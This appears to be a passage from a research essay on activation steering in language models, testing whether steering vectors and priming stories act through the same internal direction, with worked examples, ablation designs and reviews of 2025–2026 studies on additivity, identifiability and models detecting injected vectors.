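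| Model | Probability of the matching answer | Crossover point N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation for the answers was again 0.98, although this model adopted the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.96 for a task in which a model had to classify the sentiment of financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped. For traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science, it was 0.87.

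These predictions are for held-out data only in a limited sense. The researchers set aside about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and fitted the formula to the rest, so the fit always included data from the same questionnaire and context lengths at other strengths. A correlation of 0.98 shows that the formula fills gaps in the data well, but is weaker evidence that it would predict a new concept. Many of the averages also lie on a plateau near 100%, which almost any S-shaped curve would fit. The crossover correlation is the more demanding result because it concerns the part of the curve that moves.

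High correlations do not test additivity very directly either. A sharper test would add a term k·m·N^(1−α) to the formula. If k were clearly different from zero, the vector would be gaining or losing strength as examples accumulate.

### Adding up at right angles

Suppose that the influences do add up exactly. It's tempting to infer that they push activations the same way, and Bigelow and colleagues illustrate their theory like this, with examples and steering both turning one belief state towards the concept's vector. A small invented model shows why the inference fails. Let an activation have two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and let later layers compute

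log-odds of cooperating = h₁ + h₂

A prime adds (1, 0) to the activation and a steering vector adds (0, 1).

| Condition | Activation | Log-odds | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | (0, 0) | 0 | 50% |
| Prime | (1, 0) | 1 | 73% |
| Vector | (0, 1) | 1 | 73% |
| Both | (1, 1) | 2 | 88% |

The prime and the vector have equally large effects that add perfectly, yet they change the activation in directions at right angles to each other. The prime does not move the activation along the vector, so the read-out test fails. Ablating the vector's direction leaves the prime's effect intact, so the necessity test also fails, and only the sufficiency test passes. Later layers add both changes into the same sum.

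Even when a prime and a steering vector act along the same direction, their effects may not add up. For example, if the log-odds equal h₁ up to a maximum of 3, and h₁ starts at 0, a prime and a vector that each add 2 to h₁ will together raise the log-odds by only 3.

Additivity can also arise easily. Apart from a rescaling step, a model computes the log-odds of one answer token against another as a weighted sum of the components of the last activation, so any two influences that reach this point without affecting each other will add up. Additivity on the questionnaires requires somewhat more, because the matching answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No", and both influences must first combine with the meaning of the statement. This makes a readout specific to the persona plausible, but the behavioural evidence does not establish that one exists.

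In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found something close to the right-angle case in a trained model. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. When they flipped this bit inside the model and left the written text alone, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time. A function vector for the same task produced the intended next state 64% of the time, so the two interventions look similar in behaviour. But the median cosine between them was only 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the directions that stored the state.

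*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors* offers further evidence, though it is harder to interpret. It compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors along the direction in which activations vary most. The cosine similarities between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the traits in the resulting text differed little. In the most extreme case, two sentiment vectors pointed in partly opposite directions and had nearly the same effect. We would expect them to push sentiment in opposite ways, so perhaps neither changed it much.

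An experimenter can tell a shared direction from a shared readout by converting the prime's internal effect into a steering dose. Suppose v has length 10, and a friendly story raises the projection onto v's direction by 5 compared with a neutral story. This is the same shift along v as steering with m = 0.5. If a = 1, that shift should add 0.5 to the log-odds. If the story adds 2 in total, the other 1.5 must come from something other than movement along v. Resetting the projection to its neutral value while the story is still in the context should then lower the log-odds by about 0.5. In the right-angle example, it would leave them unchanged. The experimenter has to measure and steer at the same tokens because a prompt's internal effect varies from token to token, as Heyman and Vandeputte found.

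Such a conversion also shows whether the steering dose is realistic. Shih and colleagues tested two ordinary tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. The function vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the change that correct demonstrations made at the same layer and token. When shortened to the length of that change, the vectors had less than 2% of the effect of inserting the activations from correct demonstrations at that layer and every later one. Inserting those activations at that layer alone was just as ineffective.

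Shih and colleagues tested only one task and layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so it is unclear how common such a mismatch is. If a persona vector also needed a dose far larger than any that examples produce, its effect could still add neatly to the examples' effect without showing how the examples work.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives conditions under which steering one existing token produces exactly the same output from an attention head as adding one token to the prompt. When the conditions hold only approximately, the two outputs can differ by at most an amount proportional to the distance from those conditions. The rest of the model's computation may still differ even when one head's output matches, but the result narrows down where to look for a match between text and steering.

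### Where the formula breaks down

The formula holds only for moderate doses. In Llama 3.1 8B, the response to steering was S-shaped from m = −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only from −1.5 to 1.5 for moral nihilism. With much stronger steering, the probability of the matching answer drifted towards 50%, even after a long series of examples, which means the model was answering at random. The formula also gives 50% at the point where the matching answer becomes the more likely one, so only the rest of the curve distinguishes the two cases.

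*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives another reason to keep doses moderate. It proves, for a simplified language model, that the total probability of all words belonging to a concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger, while the probability of most individual words rises to a peak and then falls. Tests on eleven language models supported the theory. An experimenter who scores only one word, such as "share", could therefore see its probability fall while the total for the concept is still rising.

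Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the concepts non-linearly or not at all, or that their method may have produced poor vectors. The formula describes models in which steering works, but it cannot predict which models those will be.

The researchers also fitted the formula to averages over 100 sequences of examples. If half of the sequences made a model switch to the persona after 4 examples and the other half after 25, the average would be 50% between 4 and 25 examples, although no single sequence would put the model at 50%. Averaging over many primes could likewise make the effect look gradual when some stories work fully and others do nothing.

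One exploratory result counts against a shared direction. The researchers made vectors both from single questions and from questions preceded by examples. The cosine between the two kinds of vector dropped suddenly as soon as the context contained one example, although they should be nearly parallel if examples and steering moved the model along the same line. The vectors made with examples were also weaker at equal length. This may be partly because they were considerably longer to begin with, so shortening them to the length of the original vectors also shrank whatever part of them affected the answer. The change in direction does not depend on length, however, and deserves a proper study.

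Steering in a straight line may be the wrong way to move a model's activations. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a small Llama model long lists of random numbers and recorded its activations as it picked up their average and spread. As the average went from 300 to 700, the activations followed a curve. Steering in a straight line from one end of the curve to the other gave an average of 500 at some point, but with far too wide a spread. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value. In a money game, a vector could similarly match a story's average gift of $50 by making the model give very little in some runs and a lot in others. Comparing the whole distribution of gifts would reveal this.

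### What new evidence does to a steered belief

Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a nudge to a model's prior tendency. Within a single context, their formula barely distinguishes this from adding evidence. In the worked example, one unit of steering has the same effect as going from 9 examples to 16. The distinction matters when new evidence arrives, because two equally strong predictions can respond to it differently. If two people begin with no view about a coin, and one sees one head in two tosses while the other sees twenty in forty, both will expect heads half the time. One more head raises the first person's estimate to 60% but the second's only to 51%.

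In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used coin tosses to test how firmly models hold steered beliefs. They made a vector from the difference between records with 75% and 25% heads, and added it once, at the last few tokens of a record of 16 tosses. In most set-ups, this changed the model's prediction about as much as a real difference in the record would. They then showed the model 16 new tosses and measured how much of the change remained.

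| Model | Left after steering once | Left after a real record |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | At most 12% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 to 24% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34 to 61% | 29% |

In the two smaller models, the new tosses nearly erased the steered belief. A neutral passage of the same length about a town library did not, so the loss came from the evidence, not the delay. The largest model kept the steered belief at least as well as it kept a real one. Size may not be the reason, because this model also has a different design, in which most layers carry a running summary forward instead of attending to earlier tokens.

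Adding the vector at every token, as Bigelow and colleagues did, works differently. In Llama, this shifted the log-odds by the same amount however many new tosses arrived, as the formula requires. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift grew with the number of new tosses. In Qwen3 8B, the vector affected predictions only once new tosses came in, and it also made the model much less responsive to them. Strict additivity therefore held in one of the three models on this task.

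The form of the evidence also affects its weight. Li and colleagues calculated how many new tosses it would take to balance a record of 64 tosses. Across nine models with up to 397 billion parameters, the number ranged from 20 to 53 when the record listed every toss, and from 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. An ideal observer would treat the two formats alike. A count of examples, such as N in the formula, therefore does not measure evidence consistently across different kinds of text.

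A public goods game with several rounds is the obvious follow-up for priming. A friendly story stays in the context, so the model can draw on it in every round, while a vector added once may lose its effect as soon as the other players' contributions appear. An experimenter could adjust the story and the vector to produce the same first contribution, then show the model the same selfish partners in both conditions. If contributions fell much faster after the vector, the equal first contributions would have been misleading evidence that the two methods had the same effect.

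### From demonstrations to stories

Demonstrations are also much stronger context than a prime, because they repeat the task, the answer format and the behaviour itself up to 128 times. In the worked example, the first demonstration alone raises the probability only from 1.8% to 4.7%. A single story that never mentions the task may well do less.

A story also has no obvious N. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and asked it after every sentence how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. The ratings rose and fell with the plot. In one story, happiness dropped when the hero fell into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. Twenty sentences of such a story do not supply twenty units of evidence for happiness, so the term g·N^(1−α) has no natural counterpart. The simplest replacement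 is a separate number e for each story, measured without steering:

log-odds = a·m + b + e

If the two influences add up, the same e should predict the story's effect at every steering strength.

One measurement per story may still be too few. In *Stories in Space*, steering the model towards sadness raised its anger ratings and lowered its happiness ratings, and steering towards one emotion generally had more effect on the ratings of emotions that the model rated similarly. These ratings concern the tone of the story, so the paper does not show that the story or the vector would affect a later, unrelated choice. But a friendly story and a generosity vector could have different side effects on warmth, cheerfulness and trust. Asking the model about those three might make the two influences easy to tell apart, even if their effects on the size of a gift add up perfectly.

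## How priming can confirm or refute a claim about a steering vector

Suppose a researcher claims that a vector v is a model's cooperation direction. We can test the claim with stories because they change how much the model cooperates in a way that doesn't depend on how the researcher built v. The claim has four versions, and the evidence that would count against it depends on which one the researcher means.

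| Version of the claim | Priming result that counts against it |
|---|---|
| Read-out | New cooperative stories make the model cooperate more, but the projection onto v is no higher than after neutral stories |
| Sufficiency | After a neutral story, adding enough of v to match the projection after a cooperative story leaves cooperation unchanged |
| Necessity | Resetting the projection to its neutral value while the cooperative story is in the context leaves the story's effect intact |
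| Equivalence | A story and a dose of v that raise cooperation equally in one game have different effects in other games |

The experiment can test v only if the priming stories change the model's choices. If the stories still do so after v is removed, the model must have another route to cooperation. This refutes the claim that v is the only cooperation direction, but v could still be one of several.

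Passing the read-out test is only weak support for a claim about a steering vector. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had four open-weight models play 144 simple two-player games, sometimes instructing them, for example, to avoid inequality or to maximise their own payoff. They could identify a model's instruction from its activations almost perfectly. But in games where the instruction pointed to a particular action, the inequality instruction changed how often the models chose that action by 64 percentage points on average, while the own-payoff instruction changed it by only 9.

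### The nearest existing tests

No published study appears to have removed a value vector while a subtle prime was in the context, so whether priming requires such a vector remains untested. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues lowered gifts under a "generous" role instruction, but they did so by replacing 328 features at once instead of removing one vector.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied errors of judgement by putting "reasoning guidance" before a task. The guidance encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut, such as paying more attention to the first item in a list. They computed a direction from the difference between the two kinds of guidance, and steering against it reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%. However, the guidance is close to an instruction, and the concepts are not values. In a Qwen model, steering also lowered performance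 on other tasks by up to 19 points, so some of its effect may have come from general damage to the model.

Removing value-relevant directions without a prime has had mixed results. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that models have readable directions for empathy, but that removing them made no practical difference except for one direction in a Gemma model. Removing that one lowered an automated empathy score by 0.40 points more than removing random directions did. So if removing a direction has no effect on a primed model, the reason could be that removal rarely works rather than that the prime bypasses the direction.

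### A full experiment

The vector should come from texts unlike the primes. For example, a researcher could write short office scenes that stop just before a character helps a colleague or refuses to, record the activation at that point, and subtract the average activation for refusing from the average for helping. The primes could be stories about sailors, farmers or climbers, with none of the office vocabulary.

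Each setting would have four stories of equal length. In the cooperative story the sailors share their water, and in the hostile one they steal it from each other. In the pleasant story each sailor enjoys the sunset alone, and in the neutral one a sailor mends a sail. Twenty settings would give 80 stories, and the analysis would treat each setting as one observation.

The emotional scenes of Ho and colleagues are a useful template. Each was about 100 words long, and a second model rated how pleasant and how intense it was. Such ratings would let the researcher choose pleasant stories that are as cheerful as the cooperative ones. *Centered Ablation* (2026) similarly builds its vectors by contrasting stories about one emotion with stories about three others on the same topics, so that the vector doesn't simply represent "being a story".

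Adding a condition with no story would also help separate what *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) calls the presence effect of a preface from its content effect, since only the content effect is relevant to v.

The main task could be a prisoner's dilemma with options called "Circle" and "Square", where each name means "cooperate" half the time. The researcher would add v after neutral stories and find the dose that produces the same cooperation rate as the cooperative stories, then the dose that produces the same projection onto v. If the first dose is ten times the second, v can control cooperation but does not explain how the stories affect cooperation.

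With both doses fixed, the model would play other games. In the Dictator Game, it would choose how much to keep, so a more generous choice is a smaller number. It would also predict another player's choice, to test whether the story or the vector changes its predictions about others. It would then choose between lotteries that affect nobody else. A cooperation vector should barely change the lottery choices. If it changes them much more than the stories do, that is evidence against the vector and the stories being equivalent.

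The same tests also need to be run with random vectors of the same length as v. Ferraz and colleagues found that random vectors had almost no effect on two Qwen models but did affect a Llama model, where an effect of v would have been hard to interpret without this comparison. As a stricter control, they built three more vectors by the same method as v after shuffling which payoffs belonged to which game. In the Qwen models, v had a larger effect than any of these three in the games where it worked best.

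Removal needs a different control, because removing a random direction changes almost nothing. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length on average. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) therefore removes only part of an emotion's component, so that the activation changes as much as removing a random component would change it. In the priming experiment, the simplest equivalent is to move each activation as far along a random direction as the reset moved it along v.

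The table shows what to expect if the stories affect the model's behavior through v, if v only tracks pleasant mood, or if v can affect the behavior but the stories work through something else. These predictions assume that a pleasant mood makes the model somewhat more cooperative.

| Measurement | v carries the stories' effect | v tracks pleasant mood | v is a separate lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection after cooperative stories | Above neutral | Above neutral | Same as neutral |
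| Projection after pleasant stories | Near neutral | Above neutral | Same as neutral |
| Cooperative stories, with v reset | Effect mostly gone | Only the part due to mood gone | Effect intact |
| Neutral stories, with a large dose of v | More cooperation | More cooperation | More cooperation |

The last row is the usual steering experiment, and it gives the same result in all three cases.

### Calculating the share that depends on v

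For the necessity test, the researcher has to remove v both with and without the prime. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Neutral story | Cooperative story | Effect of the prime in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 40% | 60% | 0.81 |
| v removed | 36% | 50% | 0.575 |

It is tempting to compare only the two results for the cooperative story. Removing v lowers cooperation from 60% to 50%, which is half of the 20 points that the prime added. But removing v also lowers cooperation after the neutral story, so part of the drop has nothing to do with the prime. The right comparison is between the prime's effect with v and its effect without v:

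log(0.60/0.40) − log(0.40/0.60) = 0.81

log(0.50/0.50) − log(0.36/0.64) = 0.575

Removing v reduces the effect of 0.81 by 0.236, or about 29%. The other 71% does not depend on v, at least at the layer and tokens where the researcher removed it.

The neutral condition also helps rule out general damage. If removing v just made the model's choices more random, both rates would move towards 50%, which would shrink the prime's effect even if v had nothing to do with cooperation. Here the neutral rate falls from 40% to 36%, further from 50%, so randomness alone cannot explain the result.

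As a check, resetting the projection to its neutral value should leave the neutral rate at about 40%, because the projection is already close to that value there. If the influences add in log-odds, the reset should lower the log-odds after the cooperative story by 0.236, which would take the rate from 60% to about 54%. A very different result would suggest that complete removal had pushed the activations outside their normal range.

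An effect of this size is hard to detect by counting choices. The variance of a log-odds estimate from n runs is about 1/(n·p(1 − p)), and the variances for the four conditions add up to 16.7/n. About 2,400 runs per condition are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.236 with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Reading the probability of each option directly from the model avoids this sampling noise, so the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between stories.

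### Passing for the wrong reason

A vector can pass these tests without representing cooperation. If it tracks mood, pleasant stories will also raise the projection, and resetting v will reduce their effect. If it tracks wording found in the primes, the projection may stay high when the words of a cooperative story are shuffled.

Obedience is harder to rule out, especially for vectors built from role instructions. The researcher could add a sentence saying that the experimenter hopes players will compete to some of the cooperative stories. If the projection falls sharply but the model keeps cooperating, v probably tracks the experimenter's wishes more than the model's own choice.

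A vector can also act directly on the answer. Ferraz and colleagues built a vector for how strongly the payoffs favour one action, then removed the component that promotes one answer letter over the other. If a is a direction of length one for that difference, the corrected vector is

v' = v − (v·a)a

At layer 79 of the Qwen models, this correction removed almost all of the steering effect, so the vector had mainly been making a letter more likely. At layer 65, the effect was largely unchanged. Testing only layer 79 without the correction would have suggested that the vector for payoffs worked. A vector for generosity needs a similar check for whether it just makes the model write larger numbers.

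### Failing for the wrong reason

Removing v may leave the prime's effect unchanged even if v contributes to it, because another direction may carry the same information. To test for this, the researcher can remove the rest of the story's average shift (the part at right angles to v), both alone and together with v. If removing either part alone has little effect but removing both eliminates the prime's effect, the two parts are redundant.

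*Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that removing a direction for morality once did not reliably change a model's moral ratings, but subtracting the component twice did. The paper mentions redundancy as one possible reason. However, subtracting twice reverses the component, so it is not a stronger test of necessity. Suppose a neutral story has a projection of 1 onto a cooperation direction and a cooperative story has a projection of 3. Subtracting once sets both to 0, while subtracting twice gives −1 and −3. The cooperative story then pushes the model away from cooperation more than the neutral one does, so the prime's effect may shrink even if another direction carries all of it.

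The researcher may also have chosen the wrong layer. In *CogBias*, biases in judging probabilities required strong steering in early layers, while social biases responded to weak steering in the middle layers. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a single vector often works, but finding the right layer and strength can take many trials. They found that good layers tend to be ones where the differences between paired prompts point in similar directions just before the answer. Searching only those layers cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by about 40%.

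Steering may work poorly even at the best layer if the concept's direction changes with the situation. Robertson and colleagues found that such concepts took longer to tune and still gave worse results. Cooperation could be such a concept if sharing water and keeping a promise have different directions and their average fits neither well.

The choice of tokens at which to reset v also matters. Sauter and Schirmer changed their model's response to moral context most effectively by steering at every token, probably because the response does not form at a single point at the end of the prompt. Resetting v only at the last token could also miss what the model stored while processing the story.

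A dose that makes the text incoherent can also cause a vector to fail the test. The researcher should choose the layer, tokens and dose on one set of stories and test them on another. Otherwise, a search over 30 layers and 10 doses gives 300 chances to find a false pass.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Suppose v passes every steering test. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that this still doesn't identify v, because many other vectors would have passed as well. For a small dose m, they approximate the change in the model's output scores as

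change ≈ m·Jv

J is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one token's score when one number in the activation increases slightly. If some vector n has no effect on the scores, then Jn = 0 and

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

So v + n has the same effect as v, and so does v plus any multiple of n.

In the earlier invented model, the log-odds of cooperating are h₁ + h₂, and a story moves the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Adding n = (1, −1) does not change the log-odds, so adding any one of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (2, −1) raises them by 1.

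| Steering vector | Effect of adding it | Story's projection onto its direction | Story's effect after removing its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.6 |

Priming tests can distinguish between these vectors when steering cannot, because they use the story's effect on the model's activation as well as the model's output. This is the best argument for combining priming with measurements inside the model. The tests still cannot identify one true vector, since another story might change the activation differently and favour another vector.

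The proof assumes that the researcher works at a single layer, that the later layers respond smoothly, that the dose is small enough for the linear approximation, and that some directions do not affect the output. An exact match would require a direction n that has no effect after any prompt, but J changes with the prompt, and the proof does not show that one n works for every prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions in which activations varied appreciably across 200 prompts, and found about 60 in a Llama model and 116 to 139 in a Qwen model. This measures how activations usually vary, but does not directly test which directions have no effect on later layers. The count also could not have exceeded 200 if each prompt supplied one activation.

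Their experiments support a weaker conclusion, that different vectors can produce similar trait scores while changing the output in different ways. Adding a random vector perpendicular to v changed scores for traits such as politeness very little, with an average d of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. In one test, though, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of equal length changed the next-token scores about as much as steering had. Tests on several games and unrelated tasks might distinguish such vectors.

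### Source texts and contrast pairs

What we can conclude about v also depends on the texts used to compute it. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method fixed and varied only the source of the activations. They steered three models to mention certain things, adopt a style, refuse requests or talk nonsense, and counted a reply as a success if it was readable and showed the intended behaviour.

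| Source of the activations | Average success |
|---|---|
| Request for the behaviour, last token before the answer | 48% |
| Request and answer, average over all tokens | 43% |
| Request only, average over all tokens | 33% |
| Answer only, average over all tokens | 20% |

Vectors taken from the answer were the weakest, even though the answer shows the behaviour most clearly. Ye and colleagues conclude that good vectors capture what the model is about to do more than what it has already written. The office scenes in the full experiment therefore stop before the character acts.

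Their best method subtracts the activation for the end of the prompt, without the part that calls for the behaviour, from the activation for the full prompt. With simple averaging, using this method instead of ordinary positive-minus-negative pairs raised success from 60% to 86% in Gemma, from 35% to 55% in Llama and from 58% to 73% in Qwen. The priming equivalent would be to subtract the activation for a game on its own from the activation for the same game after a story. But this difference also includes the effect of having any story, so the researcher should also subtract the same difference measured with a neutral story.

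No single source of steering vectors is best for every model. In Qwen, averaging over the request and answer worked slightly better than using the last token before the answer. Robertson and colleagues also averaged over the answer, because the resulting vectors steered better in their tests. If one cooperation vector fails, one from a different source may still pass, so testing two or three sources would show whether the failure concerns cooperation or only one way of extracting it.

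The contrast between the texts can also introduce artefacts. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) point out that the two sides often differ in length, sentence structure, wording or answer format, and that the vector may capture these differences. They give this as the reason for their method but do not measure each artefact separately.

Their own contrasts are unusually well matched. To separate "bank" from "treasury", they ask a model to guess each word from a list of clues. Both lists contain "money" and "finance", but the list for "bank" adds "teller" and "account", while the one for "treasury" adds "bonds" and "reserve". Filters reject pairs that give away the answer or differ in length by more than two tokens, and only about a quarter pass. On a scale from 0 to 2, the vectors scored 1.28 for steering Llama 3.1 8B towards the target word in suitable sentences, and 0.18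 in unrelated ones.

A cooperation vector could use similar word lists. Both lists would include "partner", "task" and "deadline", but one would add "pooled" and "jointly" and the other "rival" and "alone". The main tests in *AutoLexSteer* concern word meanings, so it is uncertain how well this would work for a value. Even so, length or format could not easily explain agreement between a vector built from word lists and one built from office scenes.

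### Steering methods that fail in other models

A result from one model may not hold in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. One method, DoLa, compares a model's predictions at the last layer with those at an earlier layer to favour true answers. It raised accuracy on one measure of truthfulness from 26% to 32% in the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, left Llama 3 8B at 32%, and lowered Qwen 2 7B from 39% to 37%.

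A poor choice of layer or strength, which Robertson and colleagues would blame for many steering failures, cannot easily explain all the failures that Da Silva and colleagues found. For function vectors, they searched every layer, eight numbers of attention heads and eight strengths. But none of the three methods they tested uses a vector for a value, so their study does not show how often a cooperation vector would fail. Evidence that v is one model's cooperation direction also does not show that models in general have one, so a researcher should run the priming experiment on several model families and count the failures.

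### Models that notice the vector

A prime and a vector could also have different effects because the model detects one of them. If a model detects something odd in its own processing, it may respond more cautiously and cooperate less, even if v represents cooperation perfectly.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that some open-weight models can detect an injected vector. The researchers told a model that they might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one. At a moderate injection strength, Gemma 3 27B answered yes in 10.8% of the trials with an injection and in none without. After the researchers removed a direction linked to refusing requests, these figures rose to 63.8% and 7.3%. Before any instruction tuning, the model reported injections about equally often with and without one. The ability appeared with training on pairs of better and worse answers.

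Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, dispute that models recognise an injection as an injection. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often labelled these trials as injections too. The models still failed to tell the two kinds of trial apart when they could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be sensitive to something unusual.

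This dispute has limited bearing on priming, because a general sense that something is unusual could change a model's choices as easily as accurate detection could. The obsession prompt is also an explicit role instruction, so the result does not show that a subtle story would seem unusual. A model might treat the story as ordinary text and the vector as a disturbance.

Some evidence suggests that this is only a small problem at realistic doses. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) found that seven models detected between 0 and 8% of injected concepts before special training. After training, the best model detected 95.5%, but in the one model where they varied the dose, detection was close to zero at low doses. Detection also did not help the trained models resist steering. Their answers were easier to steer than before training, although the training itself may have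 caused this. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, detection was less reliable when the prompt did not mention injections, and the prompt for a money game wouldn't mention them.

The researcher can still check whether the model detects v by asking the detection question in separate runs, at the same dose as in the game. A vector for an unrelated concept, such as bread, is a better control than a random vector, because a model may notice meaningful vectors more often. In one test, a trained Gemma model correctly dismissed random vectors 94% of the time. The dose of the bread vector should be one that the model detects as often as v. If the bread vector lowers cooperation compared with no vector, v probably causes a similar drop regardless of its concept, so the researcher should measure v's effect against the bread vector.
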